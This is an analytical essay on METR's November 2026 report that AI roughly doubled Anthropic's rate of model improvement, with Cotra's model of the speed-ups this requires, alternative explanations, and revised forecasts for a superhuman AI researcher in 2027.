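The November revision was largely a response to a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study behind it. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

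Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. It dated each internal model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it. The internal date matters because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it.

METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a benchmark index. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year after that, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

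METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more when it began in late 2025. One researcher told METR in an interview that some ideas used to take a day or two just to program and run, so having AI do this made it worth trying more of them. Another gave agents ten ideas at a time. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

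Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Readers can check that scores rose faster, but they must rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

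Anthropic's estimates were similar but more cautious. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. A doubling due to AI is the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

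### Faster workers, faster algorithms and faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must get much more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log C + log A, so the growth rates of C and A add. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms normally contribute half of the total growth. If AI speeds up only that half, the scenario's multiplier for algorithmic progress has to reach 3 for overall progress to double.

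Researchers also have to speed up by more than algorithms do, because finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as work. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments are equally important:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If the computing power for experiments keeps to its usual growth, making algorithmic progress m times as fast requires m² times as much labour.

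| What gets faster | If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast | If AI makes overall progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 1.7 | 2 |
| Progress in algorithms | 2.4 | 3 |
| Researchers' work | About 6 | 9 |

These are the speed-ups needed when the acceleration starts. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers at Anthropic would now have to be about ten times as fast, with each doing ten days of work in a day. That is worth more than a team of ten, which would spend much of its time coordinating.

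Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. Their reports are still weak support for that estimate, because programmers in METR's first trial judged their own speed so badly. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

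In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this to mean that AI was as useful as having staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It considered that very unlikely, and would have predicted advanced AI much sooner if it were true. METR's estimate implies an even larger speed-up only six months later, unless experiments matter less than Cotra assumes or something other than AI explains more of the trend.

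### Other explanations for the trend

The acceleration might have been a single jump. If Anthropic's models had gained 14 points at once when Mythos arrived and otherwise continued at 15 points a year, they would also have gained 29 points in that year, but the following year's gain would return to 15. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation, but he thinks the internal models rule it out because they kept improving quickly after Mythos.

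They don't rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum member redrew METR's graph and found that it fitted a jump with Mythos and then growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay thinks progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for most of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast.

Anthropic has also been hiring. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned this, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. A change in training methods is another possible explanation, since a better kind of training can speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

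Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, although the evidence for METR's conclusion is redacted.

Measurement problems could also explain part of the result. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when it included models from every developer. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores showed, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic sped up less than the graph suggests.

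None of these explanations fits everything METR described, and its staff saw far more than the public has. Mowshowitz notes that the result surprised people who know the subject well. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. An acceleration well above 1.3 times is probably real, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether AI has contributed most of it.

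### Is the world five months ahead of AI 2027?

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI's speed-up of progress was about five months ahead of the scenario. They estimated that AI's contribution made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This follows from METR's figures, in which progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7).

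AI 2027 gives its multipliers for algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, an overall multiplier of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4 (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). The scenario's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 2 during 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027, so it passes 2.4 by that January at the latest. On that assumption, the real world is at most about two months ahead of the scenario.

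Lifland and colleagues got five months with a different method. According to 新智元, they had their current model reproduce the approximate course of AI 2027, and in that reproduction overall progress reached 1.7 times its historical speed in about April 2027. The simple conversion gives 2.5 times for that month, because the scenario's multiplier is already 4. One reason for the difference is that a better algorithm improves a company's models only after the company has used it in a training run. The forecasters added this delay to their model in August 2026.

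Including the delay is sensible, since METR measured finished models and not research results. But it means that the world is five months ahead of a reconstruction of AI 2027, using a model that didn't exist when the scenario came out. The result is also sensitive to how one reads METR's graph. The following figures assume in each case that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration:

| Reading of the trend | Overall speed-up | AI's contribution | Multiplier for algorithms | Compared with the scenario's published multipliers |
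|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | Up to two months ahead |
| dprkay's jump followed by faster growth | 1.63 | 1.5 | 2.0 | About on schedule |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | Behind |

Even the middle row would be remarkable given the February assessment, in which AI's effect on research had the worst grade of any prediction in the scenario, at 17% of the expected pace. The two assessments are not directly comparable, because the February one used the forecasters' guesses about how much AI helped and METR's used benchmark scores from one company. Still, the December 2025 model had moved the dates back largely because it projected less help from AI before coding was fully automated, and METR's estimate suggests that this correction went too far.

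### Why all the forecasters returned to 2027

All the forecasters on the November update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AIs will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest reason for the change, and urged an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

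They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
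| Extend employees' own reports of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Keeping only the runs that match METR's figure therefore discards nearly all of them. If the model was wrong for some reason it doesn't represent, the remaining runs may match by coincidence and still be wrong about what comes next. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

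In the runs that match, AI usually has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. In the scenario, Agent-2's research taste has only reached the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff in January 2027. Ten days after the update, METR published its finding that none of the evaluations models had designed was useful, which is hard to reconcile with a median researcher's taste. Real models may still be that good at choosing between experiments whose results are easy to score.

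The other methods are less extreme, and most are conservative in one respect, because they don't assume that AI will speed up research any further. But several rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Kokotajlo's three methods also agreed in August, and the forecasters replaced their answer within three months.

FutureSearch's forecast of 2031 for the superhuman coder now looks very late beside these dates, but it includes delays from government intervention, whereas AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments intervene in 2027, the superhuman researcher could arrive years later than AI Futures Project forecasts, even if the forecast is right about the technology.

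### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and, by 2028, a "legitimate AI researcher" able to carry out entire research projects, as Harvey (2025) reports in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*.

OpenAI met the first deadline by its own definition and measurements. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require a success rate, so an agent can qualify by completing some tasks that take days even if it fails at many much shorter ones. The 12-minute horizon that Naam took from OpenAI's figures suggests that such failures do occur.

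Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to train larger models.

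By March 2028, its next deadline, OpenAI wants an automated researcher that can set its own research questions. It wants the system to work under human supervision even then, so it could meet this goal without a superhuman AI researcher. AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before that deadline.
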